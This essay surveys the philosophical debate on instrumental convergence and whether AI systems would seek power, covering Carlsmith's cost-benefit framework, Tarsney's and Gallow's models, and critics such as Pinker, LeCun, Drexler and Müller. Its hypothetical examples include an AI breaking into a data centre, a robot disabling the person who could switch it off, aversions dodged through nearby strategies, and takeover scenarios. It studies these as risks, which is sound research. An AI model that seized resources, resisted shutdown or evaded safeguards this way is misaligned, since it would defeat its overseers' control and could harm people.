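Gallow posted a draft of the paper online as *Instrumental Convergence?*, and one commenter objected that its models leave out ways for an agent to improve its later position. For example, an agent that will make a million small changes to the world could use its first step to improve its technology, making every later change ten times as large. The commenter thought most random goals would make this worthwhile.

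Gallow replied that if you compare one particular plan that starts with the improvement to one that doesn't, each is equally likely to be the better plan. He added that if power gives an agent more choices, more plans will start by gaining it, but those plans will also tend to leave more to chance. The first effect would bias the agent toward gaining power and the second against it, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger.

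The commenter answered that comparing two particular plans doesn't show how often the best plan overall will start with the improvement. If the number of actions stayed the same and their effects were certain, neither bias would apply, but the better technology would still seem useful.

Whether power is useful to such an agent depends on whether the values of different worlds are independent. Suppose an agent has to place a statue in a town. By hand, it can reach three spots a metre apart. With a cart, it can reach three more in different parts of town. If the values of all six spots are independent, the best one is equally likely to be nearby or distant, so the agent is no more likely to want the cart than not. But if spots a metre apart have almost the same value, the three nearby spots amount to one option. The best spot is then a distant one about three times in four, so the agent will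 usually want the cart.

Several commenters objected to Gallow's independence assumption, arguing that an agent should value similar worlds similarly. This seems true of almost any goal we can describe. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably also like a world with a million and one. The assumption avoids favouring any particular world, but it also removes the patterns in an agent's goals that make tools and resources useful.

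### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, a diagram that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or something happens by chance. Each branch eventually ends in an outcome. Once the agent has a strategy for all its choices, it faces a "lottery", a list of each outcome's probability. The agent has more power at positions in the tree where it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

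Tarsney then asks how often an agent with random goals would choose the more powerful of two positions, and distinguishes three strengths of convergence:

- Weak: the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other.
- Strict: it is more likely to choose the more powerful position.
- Absolute: it chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

Suppose an agent will end up living in Athens, Berlin or Cairo, and cares only about which city it ends up in. The table gives an example for each of Tarsney's four definitions of "more power", with the strongest convergence he proves for that definition. The percentages assume that the agent never likes two cities equally, and that it tosses a coin when its two positions are equally good.

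| What counts as more power | Less powerful position | More powerful position | Chance of choosing more power | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: all the same lotteries, and others | Athens for certain | Athens or Berlin, whichever it chooses | 75% | Strict |
| Interiority: the range of lotteries extends further in every direction | An equal chance of each city | A 50% chance of any city it chooses, and 25% for each of the others | 100% | Absolute |
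| Permuted inclusion: inclusion after swapping outcomes | Athens 1/2, Berlin 1/3, Cairo 1/6 | Either Athens 1/3, Berlin 1/2, Cairo 1/6, or Athens 1/6, Berlin 2/3, Cairo 1/6 | 50% | Weak |
| Permuted interiority: interiority after swapping outcomes | Cairo 80%, Athens 10%, Berlin 10% | Athens for certain, Berlin for certain, or an even chance of Athens and Cairo | More than 2/3 | Strict |

In the inclusion example, an agent that prefers Berlin needs the extra option. An agent that prefers Athens can get it from either position, so it tosses a coin. Overall, the chance that a random agent picks the position with the extra option is 75%. In the interiority example, the agent always wants the extra control because it can use it to shift some probability toward a city it likes better.

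The definitions that allow swapping can compare positions with different outcomes, but they don't always favour the position with more lotteries. In Tarsney's example of permuted inclusion, swapping Athens and Berlin turns the first position's only lottery into one of the second's. But the agent chooses the first position if it prefers Athens and the second if it prefers Berlin, so the extra lottery doesn't affect how often it chooses the second.

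An agent may also accept some risk to gain power. Suppose its utilities for the three cities are 1, 0.5 and 0. An equal chance of each gives it an expected utility of 0.5, and being able to favour one city raises this to 0.625. It would accept up to a 20% risk of being stuck in its least favourite city to get that control.

Some of Bostrom's convergent means fit these definitions, with some idealisation. Tarsney assumes that a living agent could have the same effect on the world as a dead one by doing nothing. An agent that survives therefore has every lottery it would have if it died, and usually many more. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney calls the connection more tenuous for resources such as money and energy, which may extend the range of lotteries in every direction, but only if they help with every possible aim.

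Real choices rarely fit the definitions of inclusion and interiority, because doing one thing usually prevents an agent from doing another. An agent that spends years getting rich gives up whatever else it could have done in those years. Tarsney admits that real agents will rarely if ever face options that either definition can rank, but thinks the definitions may still describe some real choices approximately.

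### Easy to please and hard to please

Tarsney proves that no measure can rank every position by its power and always predict which one a random agent would be more likely to choose. Suppose there are three cities, and the agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto lets it rule out one city and gives it an even chance of the other two. The boost lets it pick one city, which then has a 60% chance, with 20% for each of the others.

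An agent that is easy to please might give two cities a utility of 1 and the third a utility of 0. The veto gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 0.8 for the boost. An agent that is hard to please might give one city a utility of 1 and the other two 0. The boost gives it 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the veto. If an agent's utilities for the three cities are 1, m and 0, the veto is better whenever m is more than 1/3.

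Under Tarsney's assumptions, almost every agent could be easy to please or almost every agent could be hard to please, depending on how goals are randomly drawn. The position a random agent is likely to choose therefore also depends on how its goals are drawn, and assuming we know nothing about those goals doesn't determine this.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is an exception. An agent that can choose its city can get everything that the veto or the boost could give it, so no agent would do worse with this power. The hard-to-please agent would go from 0.6 to 1. The easy-to-please agent with a veto has less reason to want absolute power, because it is already sure of a city it likes. Nobody is likely to have absolute power in practice, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive.

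The thesis is therefore more useful for predicting what an AI system will do if it has a good chance of gaining overwhelming power than if it has many strong rivals. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be relatively uninformative if even the most powerful agents can't control most of what happens and seeking power rules out other things they might want, such as a quiet life.

### Why do the two models disagree?

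Suppose an agent will live in one of three cities. It can let a fair draw choose the city, or rig the draw to give one city a 50% chance and the others 25% each. In Tarsney's model, the agent always rigs the draw. In Gallow's, living in Athens after a fair draw and living in Athens after a rigged one are different worlds, and their values are independent. If those values follow a bell curve, the agent rigs the draw about 76% of the time, mainly because there are three ways to rig it and only one way to leave it fair.

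In a variant of this case, the agent chooses a red, blue or green hat to wear during the fair draw. The hat doesn't affect which city it gets, so Tarsney's agent still always cheats. In Gallow's model, leaving the draw alone now counts as three acts, each leading to its own worlds. The chance of cheating falls to about 52%, so nearly all of the bias toward control came from the number of available acts.

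Neither model is very realistic here. Most agents that cared about where they lived would care less about the colour of their hat. But an agent might well care about whether it had cheated, and Tarsney's main model leaves this out. He could include it by treating each combination of a city and the agent's acts as a separate outcome. Two different acts could then never lead to the same outcome, so inclusion and interiority would no longer apply to a choice between them. The two definitions that allow swapping could still apply, so the agent might still be more likely, though no longer certain, to choose the more powerful position.

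Tarsney accepts that if agents can have preferences about their own acts, no goal will be absolutely convergent, since an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it. These possibilities might then balance out, so that the agent would still be more likely than not to choose power for instrumental reasons. Tarsney says a full answer would require another paper.

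Gallow and Tarsney also use the word "power" differently. Gallow asks whether an agent would pursue the things on Bostrom's list, or power in the ordinary sense, and whether this would make it likely to harm people. He doesn't count having more choices as power in that sense. Tarsney starts with the ability to influence outcomes and argues that survival, information and resources are roughly examples of it. Both models contain some bias toward keeping options open, so Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly about what to call that bias. They disagree more substantially about how much goals depend on results. If an agent cares mostly about results, and values similar results similarly, Tarsney's model is probably the better guide.

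### What random goals tell us about real AI systems

Neither model is a forecast. Tarsney gives no argument that the goals of future AI systems will be anything like random, and says these systems could predictably have values that make them unlikely to seek power, or could use any power they gain to benefit people. Gallow sets aside two doubts of his own: an intelligent machine might have no desires at all, and training a machine for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task than to want something else. One commenter on his draft argued that the idea of a random goal is arbitrary, and that the probabilities should come from the training developers actually use.

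Thorstad takes Gallow's results to show that an argument for dangerous power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about what AI systems are like and what they want. He adds that these should include how a system is trained and how well it can learn values. Reassuring conclusions need such assumptions too. Gallow's result that an agent is as likely to prefer one act as another depends on the agent's desires being independent, and a trained system's desires almost certainly won't be.

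An agent's goals also affect how far it would go to gain power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which may seek power without trying to destroy each other, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. They say researchers are still investigating how strong the arguments from instrumental convergence are.

Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. But most of the percentages in these models are for choices where the agent can get the more powerful position just by choosing it. He thinks it would be more informative to know how often an agent would seek power if it had only a limited chance of success and failure would leave it much worse off.

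## When is seeking power worth its costs and risks?

An agent that tries to gain power risks failure, and it may also have to do things it dislikes or give up a good alternative. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) offers a way to weigh these considerations. The original version is mainly about AI systems that try to take over the world. Carlsmith's February 2025 revision covers any attempt to gain or keep power in harmful ways that people didn't intend, which Carlsmith calls "going rogue".

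Carlsmith thinks his own earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. We have to know not only that power would serve one of an agent's goals, but also what else the agent cares about and what else it could do.

### Planning and caring about results

An agent can decide that power is worth seeking only if it makes plans and acts on them. The ability to plan isn't enough, since a language model might write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting their effects. The agent also has to stick to its plan, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops. And it has to think of seeking power, which requires some understanding of how it could get power and what it could do with it.

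Most employees never consider embezzling from their company, and would reject the idea at once if they did. But a person with no conscience might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour, and would do it if the idea came up. Carlsmith finds the second case more worrying, because safety would then depend on a superintelligent system repeatedly overlooking such options.

The agent must also care at least a little about results in the world, though they needn't be its final goal. Suppose a system wants only to act in ways that an imaginary perfect judge would approve of. If the judge would want it to cure a disease, the system has a use for anything that helps it do so. The agent must also care about results far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and then use it.

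Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because a good assistant or employee meets them too. He thought the AI agents of early 2025 already made plans, carried them out and aimed at results, at least weakly. He found it harder to tell whether they considered going rogue or looked far enough ahead.

### Comparing an attempt with the alternative

An agent that meets these conditions will still seek power only if it prefers its best plan for gaining power to its best plan for behaving well. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would then have to live in another country under a false name. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how happy she is with her job, and how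 strongly she objects to lying and stealing. It also depends on how bad failure would be. She might not mind much if she couldn't get into the system, but she would mind if the police caught her.

The same comparison works for a machine. Suppose a company's AI system is working on a cure for a disease, and its only goal is for someone to find one within ten years. It estimates a 60% chance of that with the computers it has. Breaking into a data centre and secretly using the machines there would raise the chance to 95%. If the company caught it and switched it off, slower researchers would take over, and the chance would fall to 10%.

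If p is the probability that the break-in succeeds, the attempt is worth 0.95p + 0.1(1 − p). This is more than 0.6 only if p is greater than 0.5/0.85, or about 59%, so an even chance of success, like the employee's, wouldn't be enough.

Suppose the system also dislikes breaking into computers, as much as it dislikes a 20-point fall in the chance of a cure. It would have to break in whether or not the attempt succeeded, so we subtract 0.2 from both outcomes. The table shows how this and other changes affect the chance of success the system needs.

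| Change to the example | Value without an attempt | Value of success | Value of failure | Aversion | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0 | 59% |
| The company provides more computers | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0 | 94% |
| The system dislikes breaking in | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Both of these | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No chance is enough |
| Failure barely slows the research | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | 22% |
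| The stolen computers help less | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 83% |

A confident enough system would still break in after either of the first two changes alone, but not after both. Carlsmith thinks people usually restrain each other with a similar mixture, making crime difficult and unlikely to benefit the criminal while also teaching their children that it is wrong. He thinks AI safety researchers have concentrated too much on the two extremes: systems we could trust with any amount of power, and safeguards that would work however bad a system's motives were.

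Developers could also make failure worse for the system, but Carlsmith is very wary of using punishment this way, for ethical and practical reasons.

The value of success depends on what the agent would win. Someone might be glad to be handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but not want it if getting it meant destroying it with nuclear weapons. An agent that needs allies may also have to share what it wins. Suppose our research system has a 50% chance of success alone, so an attempt is worth 0.525. A partner would raise the chance to 80% but take some of the computers for its own projects, reducing the value of success to 0.75. The attempt would then be worth 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.62, slightly more than the 0.6 from behaving well, so the system would try with the partner but not alone.

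### Why older arguments assumed an easy takeover

Bostrom and Yudkowsky often had in mind a superintelligence with a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a technological lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Carlsmith thinks their argument works best under the slightly stronger assumption that the system could take over very easily and in many different ways.

If takeover is easy, how bad failure would be has little effect on the system's choice. With a 99% chance of success, our research system's attempt has an expected value of about 0.94. Even if failure were worth −10 instead of 0.1, the expected value would be 0.84, well above the 0.6 from behaving well.

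If there are many ways to gain power, the system's aversions also matter less. A system that won't break into computers might persuade the staff to give it access. One that won't lie might mislead people with true statements, and one that won't kill might build another machine without that aversion. Writers on AI safety call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem, because an agent blocked from one strategy takes the most similar one still available.

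If a system could take over with almost no effort or risk, it would have reason to do so as long as it saw some advantage in having taken over. Thorstad thinks the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, but on Carlsmith's analysis, a very weak version would be enough if takeover were this easy. An agent that can gain power so easily has little reason not to pursue it when it would be useful, so Goal Realization comes close to implying Goal Pursuit.

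Having many paths to takeover helps an agent that objects to particular acts, such as lying or hacking, but not one that objects to people losing control, because every path ends that way. Carlsmith suggests that if developers could reliably choose a system's aversions, they could include one against taking over at all, along with others against manipulation and anything people wouldn't approve of at the time. He thinks the nearest unblocked neighbour might then be fairly easy to deal with. But a system that runs a company couldn't do its job if it were averse to gaining power of every kind.

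Seeking power may also take time that an agent wants for other things. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and spend the next week with their family. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip again and again, but they would have to spend a month away from home, hacking and building infrastructure, so they would probably stay home. Defenders of the instrumental convergence argument can answer that a powerful enough machine could take over without missing anything, but this assumes an even more powerful machine than the argument already did.

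### What if takeover is hard?

If success is uncertain, whether seeking power is worthwhile depends on how much the agent would lose by failing and how much it would gain over its best peaceful alternative by succeeding. If there are only a few paths to power, developers may be able to block them. Carlsmith thinks that even fairly imprecise training, such as penalising a system for obvious cases of deception, might sometimes be enough to do this.

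Readers of Carlsmith's 2024 post disagreed about how good the peaceful alternative would be for an AI system. One expected the system's values to overlap so little with ours that cooperation would be worth almost nothing to it. If the peaceful option were worth 0.15 to our research system instead of 0.6, seeking power would be worthwhile with only about a 6% chance of success. If that option were worth no more than failure, any chance of success would be enough.

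Another commenter argued that cooperation could be worth a lot even to a system with very different values. A system that wanted paperclips, for example, could sell its work and lawfully buy a vast number of them, without the waste and resistance of a violent takeover. The commenter pointed out that most people don't share most other people's values, but don't constantly try to seize the world from one another.

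A critic replied that this only denies that takeover would be easy, and that people should also worry about lawful takeovers, for example by an AI-made ideology so persuasive that people submit to it. The commenter answered that even an easy takeover can leave an AI worse off than cooperating. If our research system could get 0.94 by cooperating and 0.95 by taking over, but the attempt itself reduced its payoff by 0.02, cooperating would be better even if the takeover were certain to succeed.

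This answer is a good reason not to assume that a system will seek power just because it can. But it depends on cooperation remaining valuable, and a system that no longer needed human workers or feared retaliation might have little reason to cooperate.

An AI takeover would face considerable military obstacles. Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that AI systems would have to take control of existing weapons, build their own, or get armed forces to stand down. The United States has over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, and most of their equipment is physically guarded, operated by people and not connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. Steckler says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with control of the entire internet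 and power grid.

Armed forces also change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one obstacle, but thinks it is unlikely to overcome them all, especially since the delays would give people time to become more alert to the danger.

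These facts make a sudden military takeover look much harder than some earlier writers assumed. They are less reassuring about systems that have years to gain people's trust, or that seek influence through persuasion and alliances. A low chance of success also won't deter an agent that has nothing to lose.

Carlsmith is unsure whether the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage. It might if progress were extremely fast, but it would arrive in a world that already had many slightly weaker AI systems, some guarding it and others working for competing companies. Carlsmith guesses that even a minimal superintelligence could easily break through today's best efforts to contain it, so he expects people to need those other systems for protection.

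That protection adds a risk, because the guards could join the system they are guarding or go rogue separately. Carlsmith expects AI development to lead by default to what he calls "global vulnerability", in which people stay in power only because AI systems choose not to take it or because active safeguards hold. He thinks this will be much harder to avoid than a single dominant machine. But a prediction that AI systems will form an alliance also needs an explanation of why they could coordinate and why they would prefer each other to human partners.

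### Do small or short-term goals remove the incentive?

Developers might try to avoid the problem by giving AI systems goals they can achieve quickly. If a system has ten minutes to complete a coding task, it may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. Many useful jobs are short, including some that would protect people from other systems, such as checking code for hidden weaknesses. But people also want AI systems to do longer jobs, such as helping a company grow over five years.

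Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about the whole future. Training might still produce one by accident, for example if a system learned that being "harmless" included preventing harm in the distant future. A deadline rules out only the kinds of power that a system can't gain and use in time. A system with a ten-minute deadline couldn't take over a country, but it may have plenty of time to copy a password.

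Even an agent with a small goal might seek power. In Bostrom's more extreme version of the agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, a machine that has to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to be surer that it has succeeded.

Carlsmith objects that even a 1% chance of losing the paperclip would make this plan unattractive, and a simple calculation supports him. Suppose the machine is 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists. A successful takeover would make it completely sure, but after a failed one, people would destroy the paperclip. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is higher than the machine's present confidence, which here is 99.9%.

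An agent with a small goal therefore still has some incentive to seek power, but only in proportion to its remaining doubt about whether it has achieved the goal. That could still be enough for it to take an easy and safe precaution, such as making a spare paperclip, or perhaps ignoring a request to stop checking if nobody would enforce it.

Some large goals can be almost fully satisfied with modest resources. Suppose two agents each have a guaranteed 1% of the world's resources and can gamble it for a chance of getting everything, but will have nothing if they lose. The first values resources in proportion to their quantity, so it gambles whenever its chance of winning is above 1%. The second already gets 95% of the value it would get from having everything, so it gambles only when its chance is above 95%. Both would accept nearly absolute power if they could simply have it, as Tarsney's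 results suggest, but the first would take much greater risks to get it.

This matters for attempts to make deals with AI systems. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith (2025) suggests rewarding AIs for cooperation, and thinks this is more promising when their goals are short-term or easy to satisfy. A reward large enough to tempt an agent that always wants more might not be worth offering. Rewards also give little incentive to a system so dominant that it already expects to get whatever it wants.

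Instrumental convergence helps here, because people could offer an agent money or computing power without knowing its final goals. But the agent could also use these to go rogue. If our research system's company gives it more computers, the system might use them to plan a better break-in. Carlsmith therefore suggests rewarding only cooperation that people can verify. The system also has to believe that they will deliver the reward.

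### Attempts with no chance of success

So far, we have assumed that the agent judges its chances reasonably well. Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that AI systems could make dangerous attempts to gain power before they have any plausible chance of success. A model can be excellent at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as hacking, but much worse at judging whether a particular hack would help a larger plan. If it also tends to seek power, it might carry out the hack expertly as part of a hopeless plan.

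Taylor thinks this tendency could arise without any calculation that power would be useful. Reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens behaviour that earns reward, might produce it directly. So might "persona selection", in which a model takes on one of the many characters it learned from its training data.

Suppose our research system has a 1% chance of getting away with the break-in but believes the chance is 70%. The attempt is worth about 0.11, but the system estimates about 0.70 and goes ahead. This is a terrible choice by the system's own standards, and it could still shut down a hospital that relied on the data centre. Raising the value of behaving well to 0.9 might stop the system, because it would then have to believe its chance was above 94% to go ahead. But this won't work if the system is even more overconfident, or if it seeks power out of habit without making the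 comparison.

Steckler's obstacles make it unlikely that a rogue system could defeat an army, but they wouldn't prevent a system that wrongly expects to win from doing serious damage before it fails. Steckler also thinks poorly controlled AI already poses a large-scale danger, though one well short of takeover.

Taylor expects this danger to arrive earlier than the danger from systems that seek power rationally, and recommends paying more attention to restricting what AI systems can do. If the argument is correct, that recommendation seems right, because a deterrent works only if the system understands that it will probably fail, while a locked data centre stops it even if it misjudges its chances. Taylor illustrates the argument with three scenarios, which show how such attempts could happen but not how often to expect them.

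## Does skill at reaching goals imply a drive toward power?

Taylor's overconfident system might break into a data centre out of habit, without working out whether the extra computers would help. Another system might break in because it wants power, or because it has calculated that the computers are worth the risk. People call all three a drive toward power, but sceptics who say that intelligent machines have no such drive often mean only one of them.

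### Three meanings of "drive"

Suppose an AI system schedules deliveries for a warehouse, and someone has left the administrator password for the company's network where the system can read it. The system might want control of the network for its own sake, as some people want to be in charge. It might have learned to collect passwords because doing so often helped in training, and now do it automatically. Or it might use the password only when that would improve its deliveries.

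| Situation | Wants control for its own sake | Has a habit of collecting passwords | Treats control as a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The password would speed up deliveries at no risk | Uses it | Uses it | Uses it |
| The deliveries are already finished | Uses it | Uses it | Ignores it |
| Staff would probably notice and switch the system off | Uses it if control is worth the risk | Probably uses it | Ignores it unless the gain is large |
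| There is an unfamiliar way to get control, without a password | Looks for it | Probably misses it | Looks for it if control would help deliveries |

All three systems do the same thing in the first situation, so a single incident may not show which kind of system we have. Even repeated behaviour can be ambiguous. Bales and colleagues describe a system trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, and it kept doing so in places without monsters, where shields were a waste of effort. It clearly wasn't picking them up because they were useful, but it could have acquired either a habit of collecting them or a liking for them.

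The main arguments for instrumental convergence use "drive" in the third sense. Bostrom objected to the word for this reason. Omohundro kept it, but he too argued from what would help a robot play good chess. In their supplement *Instrumental convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to protect itself even if it has no survival instinct. They think it might also want to become larger or smarter for its own sake, but their argument doesn't depend on this. Taylor thinks training could produce a drive in the second sense.

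A system of the third kind has no standing drive toward power, but if power helps with nearly everything it does, it will behave much as if it had one.

### Does the wish to dominate come from evolution?

The psychologist Steven Pinker denies that intelligence brings a drive of the first kind. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because it evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. A machine designed by engineers needn't have those goals. It could be like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker compares the fear of a robot takeover to worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our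 cattle.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun make the same argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They say intelligence is an adaptation that, like horns or sharp claws, can help an animal dominate others but doesn't make it want to. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

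A few species can't establish a general law, but they are enough to show that intelligence can exist without a love of dominance. Defenders of instrumental convergence have no reason to deny this. Pinker's distinction between being smart and wanting something is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker infers that an intelligent machine needn't want to rule us, and Bostrom infers that it needn't care about us. Both inferences are sound, and the same machine could easily lack both motives.

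### The reply that power is useful

The standard reply is that a machine can seek power without wanting it for its own sake. Russell answered LeCun and Zador's article in an online debate with a version of his coffee robot example. In it, a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody has given it hatred, a love of power or a survival instinct.

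This reply defeats the argument from evolution, which covers only the first kind of drive. LeCun said he already understood this point and had other reasons to think the danger was small. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He argued that they could add new terms to the goal whenever the machine misbehaved, much as parents and laws shape people's behaviour, and could build a second machine to stop the first.

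Zador questioned whether harming people would be the robot's best plan. Unless the robot were all-powerful, people might retaliate. If it were all-powerful, it could protect its off switch in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around it. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

Russell and LeCun were both right about the toy model. The robot presses the button to remove a small risk of failure, so even a modest penalty for harming people would stop it. But designers would need a suitable penalty for every harmful shortcut, including those they hadn't thought of. Russell gave the example of Facebook, which had built a system to maximise clicks and later decided that this was the wrong goal. LeCun saw this as an ordinary case of people noticing a problem and fixing it. The example is reassuring only about systems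 that people can still correct, and a machine that predicts that correction would interfere with its goal has a reason to prevent it.

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals must be much weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. Turner, who was then working on the power-seeking theorems, later wrote that this claim was too strong. The orangutan example shows that some fairly intelligent minds don't seek power, but it doesn't show that the minds engineers build will be similar, or that a far more capable orangutan would behave the same way.

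Pinker's second argument addresses this kind of accident. He thinks stories in which a machine follows a badly worded goal to disaster are self-refuting, because the machine would have to be clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. He considers balancing conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker intends to be part of intelligence.

Thorstad offers some support for this. He asked GPT-4o, which was far from the best model even then, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer told only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is good evidence that a language model can understand what such an instruction leaves out, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do during a long project. By Pinker's own distinction, understanding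 what people want isn't the same as wanting it.

The standard reply assumes that a system has a goal in the world, looks for means to achieve it, and has no other value strong enough to hold it back. Several critics accept that power is useful but dispute these assumptions.

### Can people get the competence without the agent?

Drexler (2019), an engineer, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that highly capable AI needn't be an agent pursuing its own goals. He pictures a large collection of services, each doing a limited task. A hospital might use one service to read scans, another to translate for patients and a third to plan shifts. Together, such services could eventually do everything a superintelligent agent could, including develop new services. Agents would be one type of product among many, and people wouldn't need them to make AI more capable.

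Drexler gives translation as one example of how a system can have broad knowledge without broad goals. A translation system might draw on a vast amount of information about the world, because this helps it choose the right words, and still do nothing but translate.

Drexler also argues that the orthogonality thesis weakens the case for instrumental convergence. If intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, we have less reason to assume that an intelligent system will have the kind of goal that makes power useful. For example, a superintelligent system whose only goal was to translate one page in the next minute would have little use for money or allies.

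Drexler does expect some convergent goals to appear, either because people ask for them or as "tropisms", which are tendencies like a plant's growth toward light. For example, a company might buy a service that keeps its computers running, and that service would protect the computers without valuing its own survival. Drexler distinguishes such systems from agents with a "will". A tropism is close to a drive of the second kind, so Drexler accepts a version of that kind but denies that capable systems must have the other two.

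In a 2025 essay, *The Resource Frame*, Drexler recommends thinking of AI as a pool of capabilities that people can shape and combine. On this view, asking what "the AI" will want is the wrong question, because people can decide what to build and how to organise it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues similarly in *What Does AI Want?* (2026). He thinks the word "goal" is misleading because it covers both the fixed drives of evolved creatures and the narrow, temporary targets of software. He writes that a language model nobody is using will "just sit there impassively until the end of time".

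That is true, but we can infer little from it about what a system will do once someone gives it a task. A builder who never works without a contract might still cut corners on a job. The third kind of drive requires only a goal that lasts as long as the task, and some tasks last for months.

Drexler shows that great competence doesn't require an agent with broad goals. But people may build such agents anyway, as Carlsmith expects, or training may produce them by accident. Some programmers have already tried to build one with Auto-GPT, a tool that let a chatbot use the internet to pursue a goal. The AI agents that now attempt whole freelance projects are closer to employees than to translation services. Drexler warned that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and that researchers would need to study how to stop collections of services from behaving like agents.

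### Does the argument use two kinds of intelligence?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the argument as two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept the first premise only if "intelligence" means general intelligence, the full range of human thinking and more, and the second only if it means skill at finding means to a given goal. If the meaning changes, the conclusion doesn't follow, and if it stays the same, they think one of the premises is false.

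An actual chess program deals only with chess. To be dangerous, it would have to realise that its play depends on things outside the game, such as electricity and the people who control it. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider "frame". An adult playing chess with a child does the same when they realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and may then let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can widen its frame enough to consider killing its opponents would not also consider whether winning was worth it.

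Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary superintelligent Go player. Defenders of the standard argument expect it to think that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They don't expect it to think that promises matter, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first kind of thought but not the second.

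Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that skill at reaching goals is enough for both premises. The Go player could consider whether killing everyone would be bad, since it can consider anything we can. But if "bad" means winning fewer games, and killing everyone would not change how many games it wins, then the answer is no. A more intelligent machine is less likely to hold false beliefs, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

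There is therefore a reason to distinguish between the two sets of thoughts. The Go player thinks about electricity because a power cut would make it lose games, whereas a broken promise might have no effect on its results.

Häggström also thinks a machine could reflect on its final goal and still keep it, because, like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, it would judge any change by the goal it has now. In the exception Häggström gives, a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible meets a stronger machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds. The stronger machine promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the first machine adopts the stronger machine's goal of preserving ecosystems. The first machine should then agree, because agreeing would result in more paperclips.

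The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its mind like this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer is consistent, but it makes it true by definition that a machine keeps its final goal. We still need to know which of the two goals a real machine is likely to have.

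People often don't know what their final goals are, or whether they have any, and Häggström thinks this is why we revise them so readily. He treats this uncertainty as a kind of confusion that a superintelligence would lack. But if a trained system also has many vague and conflicting values, it has no single standard like the number of paperclips, and reflection might change its values a great deal. Müller and Cannon's objection is more plausible for such a system, although the change might not be for the better.

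The debate also depends on whether some moral truths hold regardless of anyone's goals. The Go player could accept that killing everyone would reduce the total pleasure in the world, yet find this irrelevant to its goal. Kant thought that more rational beings would be more strongly motivated to act morally, while Hume thought that beliefs alone couldn't motivate anyone. Häggström leaves open whether such truths exist, but thinks the risk is worth taking seriously either way. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage.

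### Do capable systems have to maximise expected utility?

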